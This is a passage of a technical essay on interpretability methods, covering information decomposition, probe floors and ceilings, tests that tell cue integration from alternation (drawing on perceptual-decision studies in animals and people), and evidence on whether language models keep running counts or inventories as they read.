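Information decomposition tries to divide the credit more fairly. It splits the mutual information that two sources have about a label into four parts. Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source. Unique information, $U_B$ or $U_H$, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information, $S$, is available only from the two together. The parts have to satisfy

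$$I(B;Y) = R + U_B$$
$$I(H;Y) = R + U_H$$
$$I(B,H;Y) = R + U_B + U_H + S$$

The gain from adding $H$ is $U_H + S$, so it includes both what $H$ contributes alone and what is available only from $H$ and $B$ together.

This leaves four unknowns and three equations, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, so one of the parts has to be fixed some other way. A common choice is the minimum rule, which compares the information each source alone gives about the label and sets the redundancy equal to the smaller amount. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. It defines a source's unique information as the least that source adds to the other across all joint distributions that preserve each source's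 relationship with the label.

These definitions happen to agree for the two 80% cues. The minimum rule gives a redundancy of 0.28 bits, since each cue supplies that much. Both cues have the same relationship with the outcome, so one distribution permitted by the Bertschinger definition makes them identical, and the unique information is zero. All of the 0.18-bit gain therefore counts as synergy under both definitions.

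But the equations don't require this. Any redundancy between about 0.10 and 0.28 bits leaves all four parts at zero or above. At the lower end the synergy disappears and each cue has 0.18 bits of its own, which may seem more natural for two cues that err independently. The table shows both ends of the range beside the other examples:

| Example | Redundant | Unique to $B$ | Unique to $H$ | Synergistic |
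|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ copies $B$'s cue | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $H$ contains both 80% cues | 0.28 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| One 80% cue each, highest redundancy | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| One 80% cue each, lowest redundancy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, one cue each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the pair of independent cues allows more than one split. In the other rows, the equations and the requirement that no part be negative determine the split. For the independent cues, the conditional gain is 0.18 bits under either split, which is a good reason to report it first and treat the decomposition as an interpretation.

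No single definition seems to be best. Riedl and Rosas note that some of the properties researchers want from a decomposition are incompatible with each other. They say the minimum rule suits Gaussian variables but may otherwise give only an upper bound on redundancy. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more, so nobody can apply it directly to all 32 layers of a model.

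Synergy is also easy to mistake for interaction inside the network. Each of the two 80% cues multiplies or divides the odds of repayment by 4, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale, so the best way to combine the cues is to add these amounts. A model with two purely additive routes could do this perfectly, and the synergy would still be 0.18 bits under the standard definitions. Similarly, if one reasoning step gives $3x$, another gives $2y$ and the answer is $3x + 2y$, the method of Halder and colleagues finds high synergy, although the two results are only added. High synergy shows that knowing both sources helps, but it gives little evidence about whether the network merges them before the final addition.

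### Decisions and dependence in three 2026 studies

Not all studies that use this vocabulary measure information about an answer, but Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) do in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The two sources were the image and the text, and the label was the model's own answer, so the decomposition didn't use the correct answers. They obtained each model's answer probabilities for the full input, for the text with the image replaced by random noise, and for the image with the text replaced by noise.

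Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on two of the four datasets, a general test of visual reasoning and a test of whether models detect objects that aren't there. The rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, compared with 0.36 and 0.43 on the other two datasets, one of which was medical. Removing the image also reduced accuracy more in the high-synergy models, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two datasets. This supports the idea that synergy reflects reliance on the image.

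Some of that synergy, however, follows from the multiple-choice format. An image without its question gives no reason to answer B instead of C, so information unique to the image was bound to be small. The sources are also the model's inputs, so the result shows that a decision depends on both but not where the model combines them.

Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens to six models to find where synergy arises. In the models they could analyse, it typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers, weakened, and then rose sharply at the last layer. They left out two models because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions at intermediate layers. The final rise in the other models is also somewhat doubtful, because the logit lens uses a readout built for the last layer and may not detect what earlier layers have already combined.

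Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, got a very different result for one of the same models, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their sources were the average state of the image tokens and the average state of the question tokens at each layer, and they used the task label as the label. At the last layer, 82% of the information was unique to the question tokens and only about 6% was synergistic. (The abstract puts synergy at less than 2%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The two results need not conflict. Information from the image can pass into the question tokens at many points before the last layer, so what looks like information from language may have come from the image. Wu and colleagues also interpret their result this way.

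Their absolute numbers are a bigger problem. The four parts add up to between 14 and 32 bits, depending on the task. A source cannot supply more information about a label than the label contains, and even 14 bits would require over 16,000 equally likely answers. The estimates use compressed states and a Gaussian approximation, which may explain the excess. The trends across layers might still hold despite such an error, but the percentages are hard to trust.

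In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts from six categories, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and let them generate 100 tokens. At each token, they recorded the size of each attention head's output as a single number. For every pair of heads, they measured how the two current numbers together predicted the same two numbers at the next token. The label was therefore the heads' own future activity, and the calculation did not use any answer or decision.

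They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were relatively redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model, where they measured expert modules instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. The ranks show that the balance between synergy and redundancy differs between the middle layers and the others, but not that the middle layers contain more synergy than redundancy in bits.

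Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also added noise to the highest-ranked 25% of heads. This reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones, so the selected heads seem to matter for the task. But the measurement cannot show that they combine two pieces of evidence, because it does not identify any evidence. Two heads could carry separate cues and still vary in size together in a way that counts as synergy.

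### Floors and ceilings

A gain of 0.18 bits, or a probe score of 0.6, is also hard to judge without knowing what was possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs predicts without the model. The ceiling is what the full input could support. For numerical targets, Garg measures both with $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains:

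$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)} \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

$T$ is the target, $O$ the simple inputs and $I$ the full input. The difference between the two is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

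When a probe scores below the floor, its score alone is no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond the simple inputs.

The choice of $O$ depends on the claim. A claim that the loan model does more than spot words needs a floor based on word counts over the whole page, while a claim that it gathers later evidence needs one based on the text up to the end of the employment sentence. The floor and ceiling can also be measured in bits. If the two records are the only useful evidence about who repays, the floor for later evidence is 0.28 bits and the ceiling is 0.46 bits, so a late probe that supplies 0.37 bits recovers half of the headroom. If the label is the model's own decision, the ceiling is the decision's full entropy, because the input determines the decision (leaving aside random sampling).

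Garg applied floors to four well-known sets of probing results. In one set, probes on Llama-2-Chat had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. The floor, a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations, reached 92% to 98%. The role-played users had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them.

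The results for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of a board game, depended on how the squares were labeled. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A classifier based on who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while the published linear probe reached only 74%. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with a floor of 81%. Researchers who tried only the black and white labels would have missed the representation the network appears to have.

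The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine several simulated studies into one estimate. The correct weight for each study depends on its reported sampling variance and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the model has to infer from the results. A probe on the largest model's states predicted the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the reported variances. Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance dominated:

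| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The new data revealed much less about the quantity, but the probe recovered about the same share of what they did reveal. The raw score misleadingly suggests that the model's representation deteriorated. Conditional probing would also have been misleading. With linear probes, the gain over the reported variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Comparing gains between datasets, or between early and late evidence of different quality, therefore requires a ceiling for each.

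The model performed worse on the changed data, even though the share of headroom stayed stable. On the original data, its prediction error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knew how much the true effects varied. On the changed data, its errors were 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because the variation is harder to estimate from the changed data. The rest could arise because the model makes poorer use of the information that the probe still finds in its states.

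## Telling combined signals from routes used in turn

A cumulative probe can beat both the early and the late probe even if the network never combines its cues. Suppose the loan model decides half the applications on employment alone and the other half on repayment alone, depending on a detail elsewhere on the page that the researcher has not labelled. Suppose also that all four combinations of good and bad records are equally common. If both records are good, the model always answers Y, and if both are bad, it always answers N. If they conflict, it answers Y half the time.

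A probe that reads only one record predicts 75% of the decisions, with a loss of 0.81 bits. A probe that reads both can predict the decision with certainty whenever the records agree, which cuts the loss to 0.50 bits. Accuracy stays at 75%, though it would also rise if the cues varied in strength. The conditional gain is 0.31 bits, even though each decision depended on only one record.

A model that adds the two cues and answers Y on half of the applications where they cancel produces the same proportion of Ys in each of the four groups as a model that alternates between the cues. A two-by-two cue design with a single strength for each cue therefore cannot distinguish adding from alternating. Researchers who study perceptual decisions in people and animals ran into the same problem.

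### Integration, extrema detection and snapshots

In a common experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift left or right while the rest jump randomly, and reports the direction of the drift. Adding up the evidence over time, or integration, averages out the noise, so researchers often assumed that people do this. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated three strategies to test whether the usual signs of integration could distinguish them.

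Under integration, the observer adds up noisy samples of evidence until the total reaches a bound for one of the answers or the display ends, then answers according to the sign of the total. Under extrema detection, the observer answers according to the first sample that exceeds a threshold on its own. A snapshot observer uses only one sample, taken at a random moment. If the display ends before an extreme sample or a snapshot has arrived, the observer guesses. The alternating loan model resembles the snapshot observer because it uses one piece of evidence each time, but not always the same piece.

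Most of the usual signs of integration turned out to be shared:

| Observation | Integration | Extrema detection | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the strength of motion in an S-shaped curve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every moment of the display has the same average influence | Yes | Very nearly, if extreme samples are rare | Yes, if every moment is equally likely to be sampled |
| Longer displays improve accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
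| Weak motion leads to slower answers | Yes | Yes | No |

The finding that every moment influences the choice equally is the closest parallel to a probe result. Stine and colleagues measured this influence by adding a 100-millisecond pulse of motion at a random point in each simulated display and checking how much it changed the choices. The influence was the same throughout the display for all three strategies, because the measurement averages over thousands of trials. A snapshot observer who samples a different moment on each trial uses every moment on average.

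The S-shaped curves match because nobody can directly measure how noisy an observer's internal evidence is. A strategy that discards most of its samples can reach the same accuracy if each sample is less noisy. Longer displays help an integrating observer average out noise, but they also help the other two observers, who have to guess less often.

Stine and colleagues had to remove some of this freedom to tell integration from extrema detection. Six people judged the same kind of display, sometimes after watching for a set time and sometimes whenever they were ready. The quality of the evidence should be the same in both cases, so a correct model should fit both with the same value for it. The participants also did a block of trials in which all the dots moved together and they answered as fast as possible. This gave an estimate of the time they needed just to see the display and respond,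 which extrema detection tends to overestimate by 50 to 150 milliseconds.

With these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every participant. Integration did well for three participants. A leaky version, in which old evidence fades with a time constant of about 0.8 seconds, fitted two others better. None of the models explained the sixth participant's choices.

### Evidence from three species

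Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, replied with data from experiments that presented evidence in separate samples of known strength:

| Observers | Judgement | Samples per trial | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 monkeys | Overall direction of motion | 7 | 72,137 and 33,416 |
| 9 people | Overall tilt of a series of gratings | 5 to 10 | 480 each |
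| 5 rats | Which side was louder | 10 or 20 | About 42,000 to 78,000 each |

They fitted all three strategies to the choices and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Integration had the best score in all three species. The integration model had a separate weight for every sample, so it was almost guaranteed to match each sample's average influence. But the snapshot model was similarly flexible in which samples it used, and it still fitted worse.

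Some of the strongest evidence needs hardly any fitting. Using only one sample per trial limits an observer's accuracy, even with perfect eyesight. Eight of the nine people did better than the best possible snapshot observer, and six did better than the best possible extrema detector. Hyafil and colleagues also looked at trials where the largest sample pointed one way and the total pointed the other. These made up only 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of the other's, but both monkeys followed the total in more than half of them.

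Another planned test was meant to show that very strong samples had no disproportionate influence on the monkeys' choices. It was inconclusive because the fitted extrema-detection model contained so much noise that it produced the same pattern for weak and moderate samples.

The most useful test for networks is what Hyafil and colleagues call an integration map. They divided the evidence in each trial into an early part $E$ and a late part $L$, then plotted how often the observer answered "right" for each pair of values. The two hypotheses predict

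$$P_{\text{sum}} = \sigma(E + L) \qquad P_{\text{alternate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(E) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(L)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability. If the observer adds the two parts, lines joining points of equal probability run straight across the map. If the observer uses only one part each time, the lines bend towards the axes. The lines were nearly straight for one monkey and for the averages of the people. The other monkey's map was less clear, and for three of the nine people the map did not fit integration significantly better than snapshots.

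Hyafil and colleagues conclude that integration is common in mammals because the same result appeared in three species, in both vision and hearing, and in several kinds of analysis. The evidence for some integration is strong, although all the tasks rewarded observers for using the whole sequence. The finding is not evidence about language models, but the mathematics of the map applies to any system that turns two graded cues into a choice.

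### Holding the sum fixed

Let $s_1$ be the strength of the employment cue in the loan model and $s_2$ the strength of the repayment cue. A strength of 1 means that the cue raises the decision score by 1 when the model uses it. If we consider only the answers Y and N, the probability of Y is $\sigma$ of the decision score. The test keeps $s_1 + s_2$ constant and changes how the total is divided:

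| $s_1$, $s_2$ | Adding the cues | Alternating evenly | Following the stronger cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 3, −1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 5, −3 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The probability of Y stays the same if the model adds the cues, falls if it alternates between them, and rises if it always follows the stronger one. Rescaling the cues does not make alternation's predictions match those of addition. Doubling all the cue strengths raises alternation's prediction for the equal split to 0.88 but lowers its prediction for the (3, −1) split to 0.56.

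An uneven alternation is harder to spot. If the model follows employment on 90% of applications, the (3, −1) split also gives 0.88. The researcher should therefore test the (−1, 3) split as well, which gives 0.34 for this model. The two results average 0.61 whatever share of applications each route handles.

Using this test to study routes in a network is an inference from the mathematics, and it raises a problem that animal experiments avoid. A researcher can read a network's decision scores directly, but averaging them hides the difference between alternating between cues and adding them. In an alternating model, applications with cues of 3 and −1 score either 3 or −1, which averages to 1. Applications with cues of 1 and 1 also average 1. The averages depend only on the sum of the cues, just as they would if the model added them. The researcher has to convert each score to a probability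 before averaging, or plot the individual scores and look for two clusters.

Testing for backup routes requires another comparison, because either cue alone may be enough to trigger the answer. If two events each independently trigger a response 20% of the time, at least one will do so 36% of the time. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* used this kind of baseline for mice that licked when they detected a change in a visual stimulus. Two fast pulses within 0.25 seconds of each other produced more licking than expected from their independent effects. In a simulated agent that reacted only to outliers, the independent effects fully explained the responses.

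### A related test on vision-language models

The closest experiment on networks comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four models an image and a passage that supported different answers, for example a photo of a blue sky and a text describing it as grey. They weakened each cue in steps by blurring the image or replacing words in the text. To measure a cue's strength, they gave the model that cue alone and subtracted its preference when it saw only the question. They then fitted one weight for text and one for images:

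$$\text{score} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strengths of the text and image cues, and $\pi_0$ is the preference without either. The researchers fitted the weights on examples where at most one cue was degraded and tested them on new examples where both were degraded. The formula explained between 69% and 86% of the variance in the models' scores. A rule that always followed the more confident cue explained 22 to 35 percentage points less.

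Much of this lead comes from the fitted weights, which the rival rule lacked. An additive formula with both weights fixed at 1 beat that rule by only 3 to 11 points. Barua and colleagues also found that adding an interaction term between the cues improved the fit by at most 0.1 points. This result is evidence against some other ways of combining cues, but not against random alternation, which is additive on average.

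The experiment did not test random alternation, but the individual scores offer some evidence against it. If a model switched evenly between two unrelated and equally variable cues, an additive formula could explain at most half of the variance in its scores. For three of the four models, the formula explained 80% or more. The comparison is rough because the text and image scores both include the model's initial preference, so they are related.

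### What the test assumes

The cues must be on a common scale. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On a logarithmic scale, the right answer depends on the difference between the numbers plus the difference between the units. When a small Qwen model compared metric lengths that were nearly tied, so that this sum was close to zero, the exact sum explained only 2% of the variance in the model's preferences, partly because it hardly varied. A weighted sum that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%.

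Sasaki and colleagues' results suggest that the model adds its cues, but in a much coarser form. A researcher who held the true sum fixed would see the preferences change and might conclude that the model does not add them. Researchers should therefore measure cue strengths from the model's own responses, as in Barua and colleagues' experiment. For the loan model, this means writing several versions of each sentence, from a decade with one employer to three jobs in a year, and running each version with the other sentence removed. Replacing the other sentence with a neutral one would be riskier, because an alternating model might base some decisions on the neutral sentence, making the cue under test look weak.

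Measuring each cue's strength also separates it from the weight the model gives that cue. In Barua and colleagues' experiment, the undegraded text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the undegraded image, so a model could often side with the text while giving the image more weight. The weights held up when the researchers degraded the cues in other ways, such as blacking out pixels, which suggests that they were measuring something stable.

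The researcher also needs enough applications with strong, conflicting cues. When cues are weak, $\sigma$ is almost a straight line, so alternation gives 0.525 for both (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1). Even at the strengths in the table, detecting the fall from 0.73 to 0.69 at two standard errors takes about 1,000 applications per split, while detecting the fall from 0.73 to 0.61 takes only about 120. Such conflicts are probably rare in real applications, so the researcher will have to write applications that contain them.

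Finally, the researcher needs to know how cue strength translates into choice probability. If the model adds its cues, the probability stays constant as long as their sum is fixed, whatever the shape of this relationship. The fall in probability predicted for a model that alternates between cues depends on the shape, and it disappears if the relationship is a straight line. A wrong assumption about the shape also distorts any cue strengths calculated from choice rates.

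### Where the sum is formed

Running accumulation, late pooling and additive routes can all pass the test, because the result does not depend on where the model adds the cues. In *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, people judged motion that came in two pulses separated by a gap. A two-level model reproduced their choices and brain signals. The earlier level accumulated evidence within each pulse and reset during the gap, while the later level held the running total. A recording from the earlier level alone would have missed the total that the choices depended on.

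Hyafil and colleagues also drew an integration map for internal signals, using the firing of 82 neurons in a brain area linked to such decisions, and its lines were straight too. This map is stronger evidence than a signal that merely rises before a response, because *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* found that overlapping brain signals can falsely look like accumulation.

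For the loan model, the firing rate can be replaced with the activity of a single unit in the network, or with activity along a direction chosen without using the decision labels. The output of a decision probe at one site could also replace it, but straight lines on the resulting map may reflect a sum that only the probe has calculated.

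## Whether models accumulate evidence as they read

A model that adds up its cues may do so as it reads or only when it has to answer. Researchers who looked inside models found no sign of a running inventory when the models answered questions about the contents of boxes. When the task was counting identical items, some models did keep a running count, and editing it changed their answers.

### Boxes whose contents change

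Tang and colleagues gave models short texts that list the contents of seven numbered boxes and then describe up to 12 changes. For example, the peach starts in Box 1, then a watch is added to Box 1 and the apple is moved there from Box 0. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents. Because the text doesn't indicate which box matters until the end, a model that keeps a running inventory would have to track all seven boxes, while one that combines the information only at the end would just have to find the statements about Box 1.

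The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", with separate probes for each layer. Each set had one probe for each of the 100 objects that could appear. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model trained further on program code:

| Probes | Question about each object | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is it in, if any? | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
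| Local | Is it in the queried box? | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Mention | Does the text mention it? | High | About 0.5 |

The scores exclude objects the text never mentions, because a probe could classify nearly all of them correctly by always predicting "not present".

Tang and colleagues infer late pooling, in which the model gathers the contents of one box after reading which box the question is about. The mention probes support this by showing that the last token contains information about objects in other boxes, but not sorted by box. A global score slightly above chance is also consistent with late pooling. If the last token held the exact contents of the queried box and nothing about the other six, the best possible probe would place about one object in seven correctly and guess the box for the rest. Its expected accuracy would be 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/6, or about 0.29, ignoring objects that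 are no longer in any box.

A probe that always answered "not in the queried box" would score about 0.86, close to the local probes' 0.9, because an object can be in only one of the seven boxes. The same study's recall and precision figures are more informative. The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the queried box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there (precision).

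Tang and colleagues also traced how the model retrieves an object. At the last token, attention heads in the middle layers read the number of the queried box and pass on the matching object's position in the text. Heads in later layers then attend to that object and raise its logit. The model retrieves objects from the opening list and objects added later in a similar way.

The last token could still work through the changes one at a time, with each layer or group of layers applying the next change. The original contents of Box 1 should then be easiest to read in early layers, and the contents after each change in progressively later ones. The researchers trained separate probes for each past state of the queried box and tested them on examples that the model answered correctly. Earlier states were most readable around the same layers as the final state, but less accurately. One would expect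 this if the model computed only the final state, because the old and new contents overlap. For example, a box that gains a watch still holds the peach. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, unlike small models that other researchers had trained to combine permutations.

### What the failed probes leave open

The linear global probes could not find the full inventory in any one layer at the last token, but it might still exist at other tokens. A model could store each box's contents at the sentence that last changed them, then copy only the relevant box's contents to the last token.

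Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box number in each sentence that describes a change. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they identified as being in the box were there. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. But these probes used only the last layer, which mainly predicts the next token, in this case usually a full stop. In the same study, a different set of probes found information about removed objects most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The last-layer probes could therefore have missed an inventory in the early or middle layers.

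The inventory might also be in a form that these probes cannot read. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences made of two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. To predict well, the network has to estimate which stage of this cycle the sequence has reached. Linear regression recovered these estimates from all the layers joined together, but not from any single layer. Another researcher built a network by hand that solved the same task perfectly without representing the estimates linearly at all. Tang and colleagues' global probes were linear and read one layer at a time, so they could have missed an inventory that was spread across layers or not represented linearly.

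The amount of training data also matters. Tang and colleagues used around 5,000 sentences, each mentioning roughly ten of the 100 objects, so each global probe had only a few hundred sentences about its own object, spread over seven boxes.

The models were also not very good at the task. CodeLlama-13B correctly named the complete contents of non-empty boxes 2–29% of the time, depending on how many times the queried box had changed. Llama-3.1-70B scored 26–56% with the same kind of prompt. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 57–91%, but the researchers ran their probes without examples. A model that tracks the boxes more reliably may do it differently.

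The models' mistakes are stronger evidence against an inventory. When an object leaves a box, the model marks the object's name as removed, regardless of which box it left. This works as long as every object appears only once, but it predicts an error when the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. An accurate inventory would leave Box 3 unchanged. CodeLlama-13B dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When the researchers erased the mark from CodeLlama's internal state at the word "hat", the model correctly named the hat in 66% of the cases where it had failed.

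When an object left one box and then went into another, the larger model wrongly omitted it in only 1% of cases, compared with 62% for CodeLlama. So the larger model must use the order of events to some extent, although it could do this at the last token without tracking the boxes' contents as it reads.

### Counting letters

A running total should be much easier to keep if the model is told at the start what to count. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven language models a task of this kind. The instructions name two target letters, such as E and H, and the model then receives one letter per conversational turn. At the end it has to say which target appeared more often. The standard condition used 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other.

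A tally that goes up by one for each E and down by one for each H solves this exactly. The researchers inserted the reply "WAIT" at every turn except the last, so that the model saw the whole sequence. The model then answered from the same conversation, either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

To find out how much each letter influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the final decision scores:

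$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i$$

Here $y$ is the model's score for one target minus its score for the other, and $b$ is a constant preference. The value $x_i$ is +1 if the letter at position $i$ is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is neither. The fitted weight $w_i$ measures how far a letter at that position moves the final score. Every letter counts equally in a correct tally, so the ideal weights are equal.

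When the models answered directly, the weights had a small peak at the first letter, stayed low through most of the sequence and rose sharply towards the end. Averaged over the seven models, the loss for these answers was higher than that of a constant 50% guess, except in 40-letter sequences where one target led by six or eight. In 60-letter sequences, a lead of six was not enough. When the models reasoned in writing first, their answers improved and the weights became nearly uniform.

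The near-uniform weights add less to this result than they seem to, because they follow largely from the models' being right more often. In the standard condition, one target always led by exactly four, so the $x_i$ in every sequence sum to either +4 or −4. If a model always picks the right letter with a score difference of 8, its score is exactly twice the sum of the $x_i$, so every letter has a weight of 2 regardless of how the model arrived at the answer.

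The weights also describe the model's behaviour, not an internal counter, as Xue and colleagues stress. If the last three letters have weights of 1, 2 and 4, a running tally that loses half its value at each turn would produce this pattern. So would a tally that never fades, if each new letter moved it twice as far as the one before. A model without a tally would show the same weights if an attention head at the last token read the letters in those proportions. Running accumulation and late pooling can each produce either a bias towards recent letters or equal weights.

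Xue and colleagues favour the view that models have no count when they answer directly and construct one when they reason in writing. In the four models whose attention they recorded, the last token attended most to the latest letter, where a running tally should be available, yet the direct answers were poor. In the written reasoning they inspected, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, which partly determined the final answer. But nobody probed the hidden states at each turn, so the models may have formed a count while reading and failed to use it, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge.

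### A count that affects the answer

That possibility is realistic, because Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found counts that models could not fully use. They asked models how many times a letter occurs in a run of identical letters separated by commas, placing the question before the sequence. Models gave exact answers for short runs, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Across 205 models, the median breaking point was 50 items and the highest was 627.

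Dai and Fan studied six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, a linear readout could recover the count at every depth they tested. In early layers, the rounded readout matched the true count in 69% to 96% of cases, but in the last layer this share was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. Beyond a model's breaking point, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer readout fell.

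In a run of identical items, the count equals the sequence's length, so a probe could read the token's position instead. Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target items with distractors. Count and total length were readable along nearly perpendicular directions. The models gave the right count in only 10% to 48% of these sequences, even though the counts were far below the models' breaking points. In three of the six models, the probe recovered the exact count more often than the model stated it.

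To test whether the models used the count, the researchers edited it. Changing the count at the last token had almost no effect on the answer. They then shifted it at every item's position, from the middle layers onwards. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift, while random shifts of the same size did little. The other three models did not respond, and in the three that did, the effect almost disappeared beyond the breaking point.

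This shows that some models read count information from the items' positions, but editing every position at once cannot show whether a model carries a running total from one item to the next. Dai and Fan tested that more directly. They took the internal states of the last eight to twelve items from a donor sequence with a different count and put them into the sequence under test, leaving its text unchanged. More items followed the replaced stretch.

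If later items build on a total that earlier items carry, replacing a dozen states with a donor's should make the model continue from the donor's count. This should not happen if the model counts every item separately at the end. The answer was exactly the donor's count plus the new items in 10 of 13 tests on gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 on Gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 on gpt-oss-120b. Replacing the states with others that had the same count changed nothing. For identical items, the transferred quantity may be closer to a position ("this is item 57") than to a tally of letters, but later items build on it in either case.

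The same method had a weaker effect on a task more like the boxes. Gemma-4-26b read texts in which objects changed places twice, and the researchers replaced its states at the last swap with states from a different history. The model's answers matched that other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a control replacement. The model still correctly reported what the text said about the altered swap, so the edit changed the locations it tracked without preventing it from reading the text.

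Dai and Fan cite other studies with similar findings. Hasani and colleagues (2025) located an internal counter that updates with each item and relies partly on the separators. Venkatesh (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models hold nearly exact counts, but a late layer overwrites these counts before the model answers.

### Pooling again at every token

A network can keep a total up to date at every token by gathering the earlier evidence afresh each time, instead of updating the total from the token before. Small transformers trained on artificial data provide a clear example.

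The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. One version has three states and three tokens. Each state emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. At every step, the process moves to each of the other two states with 15% probability and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state, but can assign a probability to each state. These probabilities together are called the belief state.

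The observer updates its belief state with Bayes' rule after each token. It starts from the previous belief, allows for a possible change of state, multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state emits the new token, and rescales the results to sum to one. The new belief depends on earlier tokens only through the previous belief, so this is a clear example of running accumulation.

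Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data from such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief state in the residual stream. With three hidden states, every belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A flat projection of the network's 64-dimensional states closely reproduced that fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a single point, so the regression had not imposed the shape. The experiments showed that the network represents the belief at each token, but did not test how the network computes it.

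Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for a transformer with a single layer. Its attention head cannot read the previous token's belief, because that belief is complete only at the end of the layer. Instead, it adds a separate correction for each token so far:

$$\text{belief}_d \approx P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d) \right]$$

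$P(S_d)$ is the probability of each hidden state at position $d$ before any tokens are seen, and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is its probability given only the token at position $s$. In the example, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each further step, because the process may have changed state since that token. The trained attention weights followed this decay.

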